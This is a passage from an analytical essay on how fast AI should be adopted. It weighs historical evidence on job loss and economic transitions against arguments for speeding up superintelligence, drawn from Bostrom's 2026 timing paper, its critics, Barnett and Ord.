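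Perhaps the hardest problem is timing, because the tax is most useful at the start of the transition, when nobody yet knows whether AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, by 9.4% or by much more. At the low end, slowing adoption would spare millions of people a lasting loss while sacrificing very little, but at the high end it would make society as a whole worse off on the welfare measure. Building training capacity is a smaller gamble for a government because the training places would be useful in either case.

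## Evidence from past transitions and from AI so far

*Too Fast to Adjust* assumes that losing a job costs more when many other people are losing theirs. American earnings records support that assumption. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied men aged 50 or younger who had held a job for at least three years and lost it when their employer, a firm with 50 or more employees, cut its workforce by at least 30%. It compared each man's earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs and added up the difference over 20 years, discounting later years at 5%.

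Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings. When unemployment was 8% or more, they lost 2.8 years. The full results, for 1980 to 2005, rise fairly steadily:

| National unemployment in the year of the job loss | Average loss, in years of previous earnings |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
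| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

Losing a job reduces earnings more in a recession than at other times. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes the difference to stricter hiring standards in skilled occupations during recessions, which would push people who lose good jobs into worse ones.

Each extra percentage point of unemployment adds about 0.23 years to the average loss. Although that relationship is linear, total harm curves upwards because more people lose jobs and each loses more on average. Suppose that doubling the pace of displacement raised unemployment from 5% to 9%. The average loss would rise from 1.6 years to 2.5, and total harm would roughly triple, giving an exponent of about 1.6 in the earlier formula. If unemployment rose only from 5% to 6%, the exponent would be about 1.2. In the earlier example, where job losses and general misery each did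 9 units of harm a year on the ten-year path, the best length would be about 7.5 years with the higher exponent and 2.6 with the lower one. Harm from job loss is therefore probably convex, but faster adoption could still be better if the economy kept creating jobs for people to move into.

The unemployment in these records came from recessions, when customers were spending less, not from the rapid spread of a technology. Fast automation during a boom might raise unemployment very little. Unemployment also explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses.

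Losing a job in a recession instead of an expansion hurts some groups much more than others. Men in their twenties lost 1.7 years of earnings if they lost their jobs in an expansion and 4.0 in a recession. For women the figures were 1.3 and 3.3. Men in their fifties lost 1.7 and 2.1, though Davis and von Wachter followed them for ten years instead of 20.

Davis and von Wachter also found that workers' fears about their jobs closely follow actual labour market conditions. A faster transition that raised unemployment would therefore reduce F, the general worry in the simple model, by less than the formula predicts. Job loss can also shorten lives. Among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates at first rose by as much as 100%, and the lasting increase implied lives 1 to 1.5 years shorter. Pennsylvania's recession was unusually deep, so these figures are close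 to a worst case.

### Telephone operators

In the early 20th century, many young American women worked as telephone operators, connecting calls by hand at a switchboard. From 1920 to 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in more than half of the country's network. A city's exchange usually changed over in a single night, after which callers dialled numbers themselves. Because cities changed over in different years, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) could compare those that had just automated with those that had not.

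After a local telephone exchange switched to dial service, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Young women who grew up afterwards were still about as likely to have jobs as those before them, because secretarial work, restaurants and other services hired them. But Feigenbaum and Gross traced the former operators through later censuses and found that ten years on they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or not working.

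This gives some support to the case for speed, since local economies absorbed a sudden and nearly complete change fairly quickly, partly during the Great Depression. But the change was sudden only within each city. Nationally, it took more than half a century, ending when AT&T's last manual exchanges closed in the 1970s. Operators made up only about 2% of young women's employment, and AT&T planned changeovers years ahead, so it could hire temporary staff and reduce its workforce partly through ordinary turnover. AI could replace several kinds of office work in every city at once, including the secretarial jobs that the next generation took instead of operator work.

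The study also compares automation with no automation, so it doesn't test the effect of speed. A city that phased out its operators over ten years might have spared some of them a decade of hardship, or it might have drawn more young women into a disappearing occupation.

### Shock therapy after communism

The reformers of post-communist Europe came closer than anyone else in modern history to making the shorter-pain argument and acting on it. On 1 January 1990 Poland's finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies, opened the country to imports and made its currency convertible. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Sachs advised the government and became the best-known advocate of what people called shock therapy.

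Balcerowicz and Sachs thought partial reform would prolong the hardship. Freeing prices does little good if state monopolies face no competition and can always borrow to cover their losses, so each measure depended on the others. They also worried about politics. Balcerowicz called the months after a regime falls a time of "extraordinary politics", when people will accept sacrifices they would normally reject. He expected this willingness to fade quickly, and argued that painful reforms are easier to accept all at once than in stages.

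In 1994, the economists Philippe Aghion and Olivier Blanchard gave a reason for more caution. In their model, closing state firms puts people out of work, which at first helps new private firms by holding down wages. But private firms are also taxed to pay for unemployment benefits, and if the state sector shrinks too quickly, those taxes become so heavy that the firms stop hiring. Faster closures can then make the transition longer.

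The growth record is mixed. The table uses rounded estimates from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which was set up in 1991 to invest in these countries.

| Country | Reforms in the 1990s | Output in 2000 compared with 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Freed prices and trade quickly, sold large state firms slowly | About 27% higher |
| Slovenia | Gradual | About 14% higher |
| Czech Republic | Fast, including privatisation by voucher | About the same |
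| Uzbekistan | Very limited | Slightly lower |
| Russia | Freed prices and privatised quickly, then stalled | More than a third lower |
| Ukraine | Slow and partial | More than half lower |

Supporters of shock therapy usually compare Poland with Ukraine. In a 2016 review of 25 years of reform, Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy concluded that countries that reformed early and fast had more economic growth and became freer. The political scientist Joel Hellman had found in 1998 that the greatest danger was stopping halfway. Managers and bankers who made fortunes from half-finished reforms, for instance by buying oil at the state price and selling it at the world price, then used their influence to block the rest. This evidence supports going fast where reform would otherwise stall partway.

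Critics prefer to compare Slovenia with Russia. Using 11 years of data, Godoy and Stiglitz (2006) found that faster privatisation was associated with slower growth, and good legal institutions with faster growth. Different starting conditions make all these comparisons hard to interpret. Poland was close to western markets, already had many private farms and had half of its debt to foreign governments forgiven. Countries with those advantages could both reform faster and recover sooner, even if faster reform didn't cause the recovery. Uzbekistan had cotton and gold to sell, and its official statistics may make its economy look better than it was.

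Poland is still the best example for advocates of speed. Its output returned to its 1989 level by 1996, while Russia's took until about 2007. But Polish workers recovered more slowly than output. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% by the end of 1993, fell for a few years, then reached about 20% in 2002. Some of that second rise had other causes, including tight monetary policy and a large generation leaving school. The government also moved many older workers onto early retirement and disability pensions. This was persistent exit from the workforce, but it came with an income, which probably made rapid reform easier to bear politically.

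### Privatisation and deaths

Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1991 and 1994. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) argued that the pace of privatisation helped explain why deaths rose like this in some post-communist countries and not in others. The paper counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to managers and workers.

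Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in death rates among men aged 15 to 59 (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%), after adjustment for other reforms, incomes and each country's starting conditions. Male unemployment also rose sharply. In countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, the rise in deaths was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

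One early objection, which the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats from The Economist, was that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. Poland sold its large firms slowly, though, which weakens this objection. A more serious problem is that the correlation between privatisation and deaths did not hold up when Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before policies affected deaths, or took account of each country's existing trend in mortality. They also found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths in Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that it raised deaths through unemployment.

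Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski re-examined the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010), and Gerry complained that the original study ignored diseases caused by communist-era pollution. Earle told RFE/RL that Soviet death rates had begun to rise as early as 1985 and 1986. But Russia's death rates fell in those years, during Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, and rose once it ended. That gives critics a better argument than Earle's, because some men whom the campaign had kept alive may have died in the early 1990s even without mass privatisation.

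Comparing towns within Russia avoids many of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) covers 20 towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten, the employer transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, it transferred less than half in any two years. The study matched the towns on eight conditions from around the start of the reforms, such as income, health care and the existing death rate, and then asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners.

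By the end of 1998, 10.6% of the men in the fast-privatised towns had died, compared with 9.3% in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, drinking, smoking, occupation and other differences, Azarova and colleagues found 13% higher mortality among working-age men in the fast towns, with a confidence interval from 1% to 26%. The gap was 17% before they adjusted for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty. If fast privatisation led men to drink more, adjusting for drinking hides part of its effect. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) found that the speed of privatisation helped explain differences between towns in dangerous drinking.

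Between 1999 and 2006, the death rate among men was still 15% higher in the Russian towns that changed quickly than in those that changed slowly. If faster change shortened the suffering, the fast towns should have done worse at first and better later. Mamut blames Russia's suffering in the 1990s on resistance to change, but in these towns men died at lower rates where change was slower.

The result is far from certain, because it relies on people's memories of relatives' lives up to two decades earlier and covers only 20 towns. The reported interval does not seem to account for local conditions that affected all the men in a town, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Some of the fast firms may also have been in worse condition than the matching could detect. And these employers had provided housing, clinics and child care as well as wages, all of which their new owners could drop,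 whereas an insurance company that automates its claims department today would not be removing local services like these.

### Income without jobs in eastern Germany

East Germany's transition was even faster, but a rich country paid for it. On 1 July 1990 it adopted the West German currency, with wages converted one to one, and most of its factories could no longer compete. Employment fell by about a third within three years. A government agency, the Treuhand, sold or closed thousands of state firms and finished its main work by the end of 1994.

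West Germany sent the east transfers worth roughly 4% to 5% of West German annual output, and living standards there rose quickly. Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2004) attributed more than a third of the rise in eastern Germans' life satisfaction over the following decade to higher household incomes. Eastern Germany also avoided the long rise in deaths that occurred in Russia. This suggests that a government willing to pay enough can remove much of the suffering from a very fast transition.

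But the money did not bring the jobs back. Unemployment in the east was still above 18% in 2005, 15 years after the currency union. Births more than halved between 1989 and 1993, probably in part because people felt insecure, though the end of East German family policies and the departure of young people also contributed.

We can't observe how East Germany would have fared under slower reform, and speed was only one of its problems. Wages also rose far beyond what its factories could afford. The Czech Republic reformed quickly too, but a cheap currency and low wages let its firms keep more people, and unemployment stayed around 3% to 4% until the mid-1990s. With AI, prices may also matter more than the pace of adoption, because firms keep workers longer when they cost little compared with the alternative. But neither country's experience shows how that would work if machines also became steadily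 cheaper.

### Imports from China

American imports from China rose rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and levelled off around 2010. In a 2013 study, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets by how much their industries competed with these imports. The more exposed areas lost more factory jobs, had higher unemployment and drew more disability benefits. In a related 2016 study, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

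That is about 0.1% of the American workforce a year, a small fraction of the 2.6% peak on the slow path in Levy Yeyati's model. In principle, a national retraining system could have handled it easily. But the losses were concentrated in particular places, such as furniture towns in North Carolina and Virginia, where laid-off workers were all looking for work at the same time. An economy can therefore have plenty of capacity to adjust nationally and still have too little in the places that need it.

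*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers up to 2019. Total employment in the areas exposed to the imports had more than recovered after 2010. But most of the new jobs were in services such as health care, education and retail, and went to immigrants or to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs. Most former factory workers stayed in the same area and kept working, but never made up their lost earnings. Fewer people moved away than before, contrary to what economists usually expect.

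The shock lasted about ten years, and many of the people it hit had still not recovered nine years after it ended. Premise 3, that faster change ends the disruption sooner, fails for them. The areas recovered mainly because a new generation arrived, as Adão and colleagues' work on specific skills would predict.

The evidence does not show that a slower shock would have been better for everyone. Imports from China also lowered prices, and American furniture makers might have declined anyway. A slower decline would have let more factory workers reach retirement in their old jobs, but it might also have encouraged more school-leavers to go into the factories.

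### Industrial Britain and Polanyi

Slow transitions can be miserable too. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. Other historians have estimated somewhat faster wage growth before 1840, but few think ordinary workers received a full share of the gains.

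Sixty years was longer than most people's working lives at the time, and productivity was growing by little more than 0.6% a year. Advocates of speed can reasonably ask whether anyone benefited from such a slow start. Allen argues that early industry needed more capital than the country had, so profits had to rise to pay for it, and that wages recovered once there was enough. Faster investment could therefore have ended the pause sooner, though faster mechanisation without that investment might have deepened it.

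Handloom weavers were perhaps the workers hurt most by a slow transition. Their earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1830, yet the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain kept growing until the 1820s, when it reached roughly 240,000. Weaving was easy to learn, and families with few other options kept joining the trade. A faster change would have hurt existing weavers badly, but fewer young people would have entered the trade.

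Threshing machines spread slowly as well. Andrew Meikle built a successful one in Scotland in the 1780s, and English farmers adopted them over the next four decades. Threshing grain by hand had been the main winter work for many farm labourers. In the autumn of 1830, after poor harvests, labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks, smashed machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

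Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspaper advertisements for farm sales to work out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots were much more common in those parishes. To check that the machines were a cause, they predicted where farmers had bought them from how well the soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and found the same pattern. Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. Adoption was slow enough to give people 40 years to adjust, but slow adoption is little help to workers who have no other work to move to.

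The riots brought little relief. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. This gives some reason to doubt that a sudden shock will make governments generous.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the best-known case for slowing such changes in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Writing about Tudor landowners who fenced off common land for sheep, he argued that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". He thought people may be able to choose the rate even though they often cannot choose the direction. The effect on those who lost their land, in his view, depended on whether they could find other ways to live as quickly as the landowners evicted them.

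Polanyi therefore accepted premise 1, that the change was coming anyway, but drew the opposite conclusion. The Tudor and early Stuart kings passed laws against enclosure and ultimately failed to stop it, but Polanyi thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave people time to move into other work, such as the wool trade. He offered no measurements, and many historians doubt that officials enforced the laws well enough to slow enclosure much. Still, the economic models use the same comparison he did, between the rate of change and the rate of adjustment, and it fits the China shock well. It fits the handloom weavers less well, since extra time brought more people into a dying trade.

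### AI and jobs by late 2026

So far, AI has affected employment far less than any of these transitions did. The clearest change is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared the most exposed 40% with the rest.

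Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them losing jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

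Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among the young. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

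Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a good reason for caution about blaming AI for young workers' job losses. Using government data, they found that by the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups. By the same measure, it fell 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Young people may simply do badly in these industries whenever employers become cautious. Older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in the two earlier periods, but recently they seem to have held steady or gained. That difference fits AI replacing beginners' work, but the estimate for older workers is too imprecise to settle it.

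Researchers who can see which firms use AI have reached different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff in American firms that had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such difference in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

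Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Danish workers who used chatbots had almost the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The number of young people working in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at those that did not.

This study is the closest to a direct test of faster adoption, since it compares workplaces that adopted AI quickly with similar ones that did not. Faster adoption caused no measurable extra displacement. But the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unaided, and Denmark is unusually good at retraining and supporting people who lose their jobs. The comparison could also miss harm that spreads between firms, for instance if a company that uses AI takes customers from one that does not.

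More recent American figures are also fairly reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that unemployment among that year's graduates could be the highest in years. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

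These findings can fit with the payroll data. A young person who cannot become a programmer may become a shop assistant, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment but still leaves that person worse off. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took roughly ten years to catch up. Much of the gap came from starting at worse employers. If AI is making good careers harder to enter, some of the harm will appear only in later earnings.

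*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. By Davis and von Wachter's figures, losing a job when unemployment is this low costs a worker roughly one year's earnings, compared with nearly three when it is high. An advocate of faster adoption could argue that it is better to have the disruption now than in the next recession. That argument is weaker because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000.

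Unemployment also fell because the American labour force shrank, by about 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration could explain much of that, and no study has linked it to AI. But official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, so the rate could stay low if displaced workers gave up looking, as they do in Levy Yeyati's model.

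## The suffering that delay leaves in place

Job losses from AI would add to the suffering that already exists. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and many of them spend their last years in pain or with dementia. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If advanced technology could end much of this, each year of delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify than a laid-off clerk.

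The covid vaccines show how many lives speed can save. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use, or more than a million a month. They reached the public in less than a year, while vaccines usually take many years. At the normal pace, most of those people would have died before the vaccines had gone through the usual procedures.

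In the simple model of total suffering, F is the lingering harm of each year of transition. It includes any illness and early death that the end of the transition would prevent. These could make F far larger than worry and pressure on wages alone, which would favour a shorter transition.

### The life-expectancy test

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, finds a strong case for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because people will still die of other causes if it is never built. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play.

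The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice it counts people alive today. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people much longer lives. Launching then raises their life expectancy if:

`(1 − p) × life expectancy afterwards > life expectancy now`

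The highest tolerable risk is therefore:

`p = 1 − (life expectancy now ÷ life expectancy afterwards)`

Bostrom estimates that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, since worldwide life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. Forty years is about 2.9% of 1,400, so the tolerable risk from developing superintelligence is about 97%.

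The answer depends heavily on the size of the prize. Bostrom works out the cases of 60 and 1,400 years, and the same formula gives the others:

| Life expectancy afterwards | Highest tolerable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 41 years | 2.4% |
| 60 years | 33.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| 1 million years | 99.996% |

In the last row, a one in 25,000 chance of survival would be enough to pass the test. Hardly anyone would take that bet, so there is good reason to distrust the test when the possible gain is enormous. In Bostrom's more detailed models, each extra year of life counts for slightly less than the one before. His middle estimate of that effect lowers the tolerable risk for 1,400 years only from 97% to about 93%.

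### How long to wait for safer AI

The choice is not just between launching now and never launching, because researchers could use a delay to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it costs in people who die before the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

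`(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)`

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m1 is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress, about 0.105 if a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. With these values, the formula gives 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. In both cases, the best plan by this measure still has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

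The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show what happens to the wait as Bostrom adds other considerations, here with risk falling by 10% a year:

| Model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
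| Also, each extra year counts for less | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, while dying soon stays almost as bad. A better life afterwards shortens the wait, since each year of delay is then a year of worse life. The value of extra years falls as people get more of them, so it makes sense to take slightly less risk in the last row.

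Very slow safety progress can also favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 95% and never falls, the life-expectancy model launches at once, because 95% is below 97%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 4.8 years. The longest waits come in between. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but its formula gives about 31.)

Most of these waits are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right life expectancy but has 2.5% of the world's population dying in the first year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. With the real death rate in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 6%, not 18.6%. The eight-month wait becomes roughly 11 years, or a little less after accounting for the ageing of today's population. The argument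 still supports building superintelligence after this change, but it gives much less reason to hurry.

### Fast development and a brief pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the work, rather than study only weaker ones. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year for the five years before AGI, then at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year. The best plan in that case is to pause for 3.6 months once AGI exists and launch with a risk of about 8%.

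If someone could skip those five years, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years earlier, with a risk of about 10.5%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if the developer actually pauses. A company that built AGI immediately and released it the same day, because a rival was close behind, would launch with the full 20% risk. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

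He also lists ways a pause could do harm. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to armies or to less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These dangers are a reason to design a pause carefully, and most are less serious if the leading developer simply uses some of its lead for testing.

### The old, the sick and the poor

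The best launch date differs from person to person. If risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone who expects to live five more years should accept any risk below 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is down to 13%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain.

Many philosophers think helping the worst off matters more than giving the same benefit to people who are doing well. Bostrom argues that on this view the launch should come even earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average, so their youth does not reverse the argument.

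One argument for a longer wait is that a person of 80 has already had a full life, and that a child's chance of reaching 80 matters more. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because illness and loneliness so often come with them, and that superintelligence might remove both. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health during the rest.

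Displaced workers can be among the worst off too, and giving their losses extra weight favours slower adoption. Which effect is larger depends on how many patients a faster transition would save.

### From superintelligence to everyday adoption

Bostrom's result depends on a technology that can stop ageing and so add centuries to people's lives. Automating invoices would not do that, so we can't use his 97% figure to decide how quickly an insurance company should replace its clerks. He also recommends developing AI quickly but deploying it carefully, while the shorter-pain argument is for deploying it quickly.

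Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI progress somewhat, even though governments adopt them for other reasons. If superintelligence would cure nearly everything, a rule that delayed it by a week would mean over a million deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would also give safety researchers another week, and a law on redundancy pay seems very unlikely to delay superintelligence by much.

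Faster adoption of AI in medicine could weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence. If ordinary medical AI led to treatments that slowed ageing, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer pause would make sense. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a high initial risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18 if such treatments lower death rates beforehand. He doubts this will happen quickly, since new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world.

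### Objections to the test

A reader of the paper's online version raised perhaps the most uncomfortable objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that p can stand for either the chance that a launch kills everyone or the share of humanity it kills. A government plan to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would think that plan monstrous. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because the 3% who survived the plan could at least have children.

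Bostrom replied that the test shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what the test leaves out. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match, and that killing people at random would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

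The reply works against the 97% figure, but the objection also applies to the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in the life-expectancy model happens at a risk of 32%. Killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest would still be horrible. And a company that launches superintelligence knowing that it may kill everyone is doing more than letting progress happen.

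Other critics object to what the paper counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* and also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

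Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. He said concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and the two may roughly cancel out. He would address the wish for humanity to continue in a separate analysis, which he has not published and says he may never write.

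That omission matters a great deal, because even a modest concern for later generations removes most of the reason to hurry. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the life-expectancy model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%.

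Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on some slim hope of immortality. This is not quite right for a prize of 1,400 years, because the test then requires at least a 2.9% chance of success, which no medieval elixir offered. The objection is much stronger if the prize is a million years. The test also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive in lasting misery, the tolerable risk would be lower.

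### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, supports acceleration without assuming lifespans of 1,400 years. He expects AI to bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products to billions of people now alive. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that a delay would do little to reduce the danger.

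Barnett says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay to cut it by one point would not. A simple count of deaths among people alive today supports both judgments, since about 62 million people die each year and one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million deaths.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk | Equivalent lives saved |
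|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 points | 820 million |
| 10 years | 620 million | 1 point | 82 million |

By this count, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. But that threshold is right only if AI would otherwise have prevented every one of those deaths from the first day. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, a cut of 0.08 points would justify the year. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and people who want a pause is therefore about two factual questions, how much a delay would reduce the risk and how soon AI would save lives.

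### The far future

On an impersonal view, people whose existence depends on our choices also count, so extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at a time. By that estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

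Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2003 essay made an exception for someone with a person-affecting view, who would have to balance safety against speed because people now alive could benefit only if the technology came in time. His 2026 paper develops that exception, but it does not show that he has given up the impersonal argument.

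The more general of Barnett's two replies to arguments from the far future is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts cannot even agree on what a housing law will do in 20 or 30 years, and no one would accept a terrible war because of its expected benefits in the distant future. This is a good reason to ignore most claims about the far future, but it is less persuasive about extinction, because we can easily predict that an extinct species will have no descendants.

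Barnett's other reply is that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation and settle the stars. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but denies that it would leave the future without value. That depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious and live in ways worth caring about. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological brains can have moral value, but critics could agree and still doubt that these systems would have any.

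### When bringing progress forward lasts

Earlier progress may not do lasting good, even if it leaves risk unchanged. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines moving all of history forward by a year, so that every later improvement comes a year early. The effect on the total good depends on how humanity ends.

If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality:

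`gain = (value of a year at the end − value of a year now) × years moved forward`

If progress itself brings the end, for instance through a weapon that somebody will eventually invent, the end also comes a year early. People then lose a year like the present and get nothing in return:

`gain = −(value of a year now) × years moved forward`

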